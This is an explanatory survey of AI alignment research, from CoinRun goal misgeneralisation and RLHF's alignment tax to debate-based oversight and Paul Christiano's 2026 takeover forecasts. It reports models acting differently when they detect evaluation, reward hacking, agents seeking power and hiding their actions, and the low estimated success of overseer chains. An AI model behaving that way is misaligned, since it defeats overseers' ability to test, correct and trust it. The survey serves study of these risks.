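The researchers trained further agents with the coin in a random place 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time, and the agents missed it less often as the share rose. One reader of the results estimated that even 2% cut these failures to about a third, but also noticed that the agents died or got stuck more often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a different remedy. An agent trained with the coin at the right kept learning in the new levels without any information about rewards, and came to pursue the coin. Both remedies are easier in a game than in the real world, because researchers have to realise that the coin's position matters before they can vary it,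 and the agent has to encounter new levels before a mistake can do serious harm.

Koch and colleagues also examined the agent's network, which had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimate was highest near the wall at the end of the level, and a coin made no discernible difference to it. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the agent had acted on its estimates, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead it passed through and kept moving right in all 114 cases. "Move right" therefore describes its behaviour better than "reach the end of the level", though a test with a solid wall could not have distinguished the two. This is a weakness in the idea of a behavioural objective, because the goal a system appears to have can depend on which tests people think to run.

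In a later version of the paper, the researchers tried to make the line between capability and objective precise. Their method compares the probability that a path through a grid came from an agent heading for some goal with the probability that it came from a device reacting to whatever is in front of it by fixed rules. For a scripted path that went reliably to the goal's old position, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced it. For a path that wandered at random after a change of starting point, the probability was 0.07. So the distinction Shah distrusted can be clear in a simple case. But the method requires a list of possible goals with a probability for each, and the researchers acknowledged that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable as environments grow.

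This version also replaced "objective robustness failure" with "goal misgeneralisation", a term Shah had proposed. The researchers stressed that they had not demonstrated mesa-optimisation. Their results therefore support Christiano's wide box and Koch's replacement for it, but are not evidence about inner alignment in Hubinger's narrow sense. Other writers did not always make this distinction. One later introduction to the field calls CoinRun the first known example of inner misalignment, and another treats goal misgeneralisation as a problem of inner alignment, much as Christiano would have.

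### Nanda's map of motives

In late 2021, Neel Nanda, then a new interpretability researcher at Anthropic, published a map of the field grouped by researchers' motives. Some researchers start from a particular account of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and try to prevent that catastrophe. Others develop a plan for building safe AGI and look for its weak points. A third group does work that would be useful whichever account is right, and a fourth tries to clarify basic concepts, which is close to the box Koch had added.

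The same work can appear in quite different places on the two maps. Christiano's tree treats learning from human feedback as one way to teach a system a task. Nanda mostly filed the AI companies' work on it under the threat that people will get what they can measure rather than what they want. Interpretability appears in the tree only as "transparency", a tool for inner alignment. On Nanda's map of motives, it is a leading example of work that helps in many possible futures. Shah had also found interpretability hard to place, and kept it out of the main scheme of problems and solutions because it was useful for everything. For example, it can help people give a system better feedback and find the situations in which the system would misbehave.

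Nanda's map also includes disagreements about the future, such as how suddenly AGI will arrive and whether present methods are enough to build it. The tree leaves these out, although they often determine which research seems worth doing. People can use the tree, however, to ask which problems have to be solved together, as outer and inner alignment do. Nanda's categories don't show which pieces of work would be enough together, and Nanda admitted that much research fits into several of them. Still, motives may be the better guide for newcomers wondering why anyone would spend years on a given project, and a later beginners' introduction on the EA Forum largely adopted Nanda's scheme for that reason.

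## What became of the tree's branches and its author's expectations, 2020 to 2026

In the tree, feedback is one of three ways to learn from a teacher who understands the task. Within a few years, it became the usual way to turn a language model into a product. Much of this goes back to InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang et al., 2022), which Christiano co-authored.

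### InstructGPT and the measured tax

The researchers started from GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had trained to continue text from the internet. If someone asked GPT-3 to explain gravity to a child, it might continue with a list of similar requests. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the first model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. The resulting model, InstructGPT, combines imitation and feedback, which have separate boxes in the tree.

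The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a same-sized GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They also preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

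However, InstructGPT got worse at some things GPT-3 could do, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an alignment tax. To reduce it, they mixed some of GPT-3's original training into the reinforcement learning. The model then maximised

reward − β × drift + γ × fit to the original text,

where drift measures how far the model has moved from the version that imitated the contractors, and β and γ set the weight of each term. Adding the last term reduced the losses, and the model overtook GPT-3 on one test of common sense, but it still lagged on translation and some reading tests. Increasing β alone did not work as well.

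The tax in computation was small. Training the largest model on the demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning took about 65 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. But this is the tax for a model whose answers contractors prefer, and a high preference score does not establish intent alignment.

The tax also depends on model size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones, Ndousse and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). After training with human feedback, the small models did worse on a wide variety of tests. The two largest did better than before when given no examples to follow and equally well when given some, so they had no tax. This supports Critch's view that companies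 have commercial reasons to make systems do what customers want.

An alignment tax reappeared in reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu, Ilhan and colleagues (2025) took models that could already reason and trained them to handle harmful requests safely. The models became safer but solved fewer reasoning problems. Training on curt refusals improved safety the most and reduced accuracy the most, while training on examples of reasoning that led to a safe answer had a smaller effect on both. Christiano had hoped that a modification which aligned one class of algorithms would keep working as the class improved. Here, safety training had a new drawback once the models had learned to reason, though a company that combined safety and reasoning training from the start might lose less accuracy.

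### Overseeing stronger systems

Researchers have made less progress on the harder half of outer alignment, where Christiano did most of his work. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) contains one of the best early results for debate. Two AI models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story but saw their arguments and the passages they quoted. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

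The handicap in this experiment was artificial, since the human judges could have answered the questions if allowed to read the story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied a more natural handicap, people's own strong beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change. Judges who heard two AI systems argue opposite sides of a factual claim were 4% to 10% more accurate than judges who talked to a single AI adviser. The gain was largest among people with mainstream beliefs, so debate helped least when prejudice was most likely to affect people's judgment.

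In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied what happens as the gap in ability widens, which neither experiment shows. They used games in which an overseer tries to stop a stronger AI model from getting past it. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A 400-point gap means the weaker player should win about one game in eleven.

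They then estimated how well a chain of overseers would work, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted checker of the next. This resembles Christiano's idea of making each new system only a little stronger than its predecessor. For a total gap of 400 points, the estimated success rates were 51.7% in a debate game, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about finding hidden killers), 10.0% in a search for flaws deliberately hidden in code, and 9.4% in a wargame. The rates were lower still for stronger systems.

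Long chains of checks are fragile because every check has to succeed. If each of five checks has a 90% chance of success, all five succeed only 59% of the time. The estimates come from curves fitted to games, so they are a poor guide to any particular company's safeguards. Still, even the debate figure is far too low for a method meant to control a superhuman system.

Christiano's view in 2026 is similar. In an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 16 November, Christiano discussed building better graders, which score an AI's work during training and so act as a better teacher. According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence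 (AI much better than humans at almost everything).

### Which training carries over

Inner alignment depends on how a system behaves in situations unlike its training, as the CoinRun agents showed when they ran past the coin. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a similar question in older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. One of their tests put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave. They tried two ways to improve its conduct:

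- Training on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test, but not its behaviour in separate audits.
- Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma.

Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why.

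This is encouraging for inner alignment because it suggests that developers can sometimes teach a model something that it applies more widely. The failure of the direct method is just as important, because a developer who looked only at the matching test would have thought the method worked. A good score on a familiar test is often the easiest evidence to get.

In 2019, Christiano was optimistic about using adversarial training to find failures. In the interview with AI Impacts, he said it seemed "close to working", but recognised an obstacle. A system might misbehave only when it sees something that is easy to check but hard to fake, such as the two prime factors of an enormous number. The system can check the factors by multiplying them, but testers who cannot find them cannot produce the input that would trigger the misbehaviour.

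He suggested two ways around this. The testers could describe a situation in which the system would misbehave without constructing it, or they could look inside the system for the cause. MIRI thought both ideas were hopeless, but Christiano thought either might work.

By 2026, AI systems had begun to detect when people were testing them. In one of the Hinton Lectures he gave in Toronto that November, Christiano said that systems were already adjusting their behaviour to what they inferred an evaluator was looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This makes the old obstacle a more practical concern, because a system that can tell a test from real use doesn't need an enormous number as a signal for when to behave well.

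In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger thinks it increasingly unlikely that learning to predict text will by itself produce a coherent misaligned system. He worries more about reinforcement learning that rewards results on long real-world tasks, since resources and power help with almost any such task. He had earlier put the chance of catastrophe from this at 20–25%.

### Anthropic's delay

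These problems make the other side of the tree, paying the tax, more important. Anthropic visibly did this in late 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had developed the debate proposal with Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text.

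The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company wanted more time to align the model and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) from theft. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

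The 42-day delay postpones dangerous AI by much less than 42 days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose model puts the median postponement of dangerous capabilities at two or three days. The group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because other research continues during the delay, but the company still loses weeks in its race with rivals. Postponement was not the main purpose, though, and the six weeks could be far more valuable if Anthropic uses them to secure the weights.

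Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei would like a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all companies. Such a rule applies to every new model and slows the process by which AI speeds up its own development, so the delays add up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while they wait.

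Critics think this is far too little. The Swedish writer Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he took Amodei's first proposals as an offer to slow to 50 km/h. After reading the details, Häggström (2026) revised this to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He hopes that responsible practices will spread. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is a way to make other developers willing to pay the alignment tax. Lifland doubts that it can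 gain enough time without an agreement between governments, since he expects that making the risk very small would take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter.

### Christiano's forecasts in 2019 and 2026

Christiano has become much more worried. He spoke to AI Impacts on 13 August 2019, and Bergal published a summary that September. In 2023, Patel interviewed him and asked about the speed of progress. On 9 September 2026, he explained in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) why he now thought the danger was acute. Patel interviewed him again two months later. The table gives his main estimates, which measure different things.

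| Date | Estimate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | The future is 10% worse in expectation | Counts only the failure to align AI, with no time limit |
| August 2019 | At least a 1 in 3 chance that researchers solve alignment on paper in advance | For AI built much like the systems of the time |
| 2023 | 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040 | For AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that collects a star's energy |
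| September 2026 | 4% within one year and 15% within three | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control, all things considered |
| November 2026 | Closer to 10% than 1% within a year | AI takes over or disempowers humanity |
| November 2026 | Significantly more than 10% within a year | The same, if developers take no precautions that slow them much |
| November 2026 | About 1 in 3 within a year | Superintelligence, if development does not slow |

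The table's 10% for 2019 and 15% for 2026 measure different things, so they don't show that the risk rose. The 2019 figure is the share of the future's value lost, while the 2026 figures are chances of an event within a few years. In 2019 Christiano thought that even unaligned AI was "probably not that bad". If unaligned AI would preserve half the value, a 10% loss would imply a 20% chance of failure. He also called the 2019 number made up, and said in 2026 that his estimates did not come from a precise or stable model.

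The two estimates for a single year in 2026 may also be closer than they look. Proportionally, 4% is nearer to 10% than to 1%, so the November remark need not mean a large change since September. But he did sound more alarmed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) presents the new forecasts as a response to a report by the evaluation group METR on how quickly AI research was accelerating.

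The clearest change is in how soon Christiano expects powerful AI. In 2023, he gave extremely powerful AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030. In 2026, he gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within twelve months if nobody slowed down. He reasons that AI may soon be able to do AI research without people, and that better AI researchers would then build still better ones. In the September statement, he thought full automation might take anywhere from several months to several years. Within six months of full automation, research on algorithms could advance further than it had since 2017, when the Transformer appeared, the design behind current language models.

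Even with his 2019 views, the prospect of AI arriving sooner would alone have made Christiano more pessimistic. He told AI Impacts that the expected loss was more than 10% if AI came soon. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Christiano's account is remarkably close to one he might have given in 2016, apart from the timing.

But Christiano's views on alignment have also changed. His optimism in 2019 rested on several "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a dice roll that can still avert disaster. There might be no serious problem, since he thought the odds were only about two to one that there was one. If there was, people might cope by trial and error, solve it on paper, or refuse to build dangerous systems. Unaligned AI might also turn out to be tolerable.

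Most of these now look weaker. In Christiano's account, developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He had long thought this possible in theory, and says recent incidents show that it is more than a theoretical possibility. In 2019 he had said that seeing AI systems behave well only to gain trust would change his mind. Nobody has produced the solution on paper either. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, reports Christiano's view that the companies mostly hope AI will solve alignment for them, and that things will probably end badly if it finds nothing people have missed.

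Christiano also no longer sounds relaxed about unaligned AI. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he opened his Hinton Lectures by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. Refusing to build dangerous systems is still possible, but Christiano does not think the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

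Rough arithmetic can separate the two changes. Suppose any takeover within a year would require superintelligence. If superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving and the risk of takeover is above 10%, the chance of takeover once it exists must be above 30%. Slower progress would make superintelligence less likely to arrive, but only better alignment or control would reduce the risk once it exists. That risk is already high for someone who had counted on several independent ways to escape disaster.

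The change has also moved Christiano to another part of the tree. In 2019 he worked on reducing the alignment tax, but he now urges developers to pay it by slowing down. Gibbs reports that he told his Toronto audience developers should probably slow down immediately, which he said meant not training bigger and smarter models until safeguards improve. He puts security first because if thieves have already taken a company's model, they could continue even if the company stopped.
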